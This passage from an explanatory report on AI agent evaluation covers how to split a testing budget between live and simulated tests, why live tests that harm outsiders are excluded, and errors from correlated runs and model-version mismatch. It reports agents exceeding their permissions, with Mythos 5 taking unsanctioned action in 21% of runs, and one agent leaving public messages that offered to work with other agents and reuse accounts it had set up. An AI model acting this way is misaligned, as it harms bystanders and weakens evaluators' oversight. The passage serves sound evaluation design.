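Payments get ten of the 215 tests but 42% of the money. The variance of the corrected failure rate is the sum of share² × standard deviation² / number of tests, which is 0.0001475, so the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, ignoring the small error in the simulated averages. Other ways of spending the same 590 units do worse, some only slightly.

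| How the evaluator divides the budget | Routine, shared files, payments | Variance compared with the cost rule | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | 160, 45, 10 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| In proportion to use | 178, 33, 11 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Same rule, ignoring costs | 53, 30, 17 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Equal numbers | About 20 of each | 3.12 | 2.15 |

Sampling in proportion to use does nearly as well here because the tasks that are harder to simulate are also more expensive to test. Standard deviation divided by the square root of cost is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, so the cost rule also allocates tests nearly in proportion to use. An evaluator who isn't sure of the standard deviations would lose little by sampling in proportion to use.

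All these plans estimate the overall failure rate. They provide much less information about payments alone, where ten live passes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Harm to people outside the test

The cost of 25 covers the evaluator's expenses, such as staff time or lost money. It leaves out harm to people who never agreed to take part, such as a software maintainer who has to deal with fake identities or police officers who have to read a false tip.

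The evaluator should first exclude any live test that could seriously harm someone who hasn't agreed to it, and apply the formula only to the tests that remain. Adding the harm to a test's cost isn't enough, because the formula would still allow greater precision to justify harming outsiders. Even if the cost of a payment test rose from 25 to 400, the formula would still call for one.

Even a small programme of live tests can carry a large risk. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs at AISI. At that rate, ten unsupervised live tests would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one such action.

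Excluding a class of tasks from live testing makes the overall estimate depend on the simulator's accuracy for that class. If the evaluator runs no live payment tests and spends the money on the other two classes, the calculated standard error falls to 0.7 percentage points, but that figure leaves out the simulator's error on payments. If the simulator understates the failure rate on payments by 30 percentage points, the overall estimate will be 1.5 points too low, and the live results will not reveal the error. The evaluator should therefore report the payment figure separately and label it as simulated only.

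### Runs that affect each other, and models that change

The formula also assumes that live tests are independent. In the July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. On a live system, one run can change the conditions for the next, even if the evaluator resets its own machines.

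Each test adds less information when the tests share conditions. If the ten payment tests have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent tests, and the overall standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Evaluators can reduce the correlation by using new accounts for each run, removing anything an agent leaves behind, and spreading the tests over several set-ups.

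Simulating one version of a model and testing another causes a different error. Suppose the evaluator simulates Mythos 5 but runs the live tests on Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's replica, the newer model's rate of harmful action was about 50 percentage points lower in the same simulated environment. The evaluator would mistake that improvement for an error in the simulator and apply the wrong correction to later results.

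Both halves of a pair therefore need the same model version, settings and safeguards, and an updated model needs new pairs. The safeguards can matter as much as the version. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, so a failure rate measured with the filters off could greatly overstate the rate for the product customers use.
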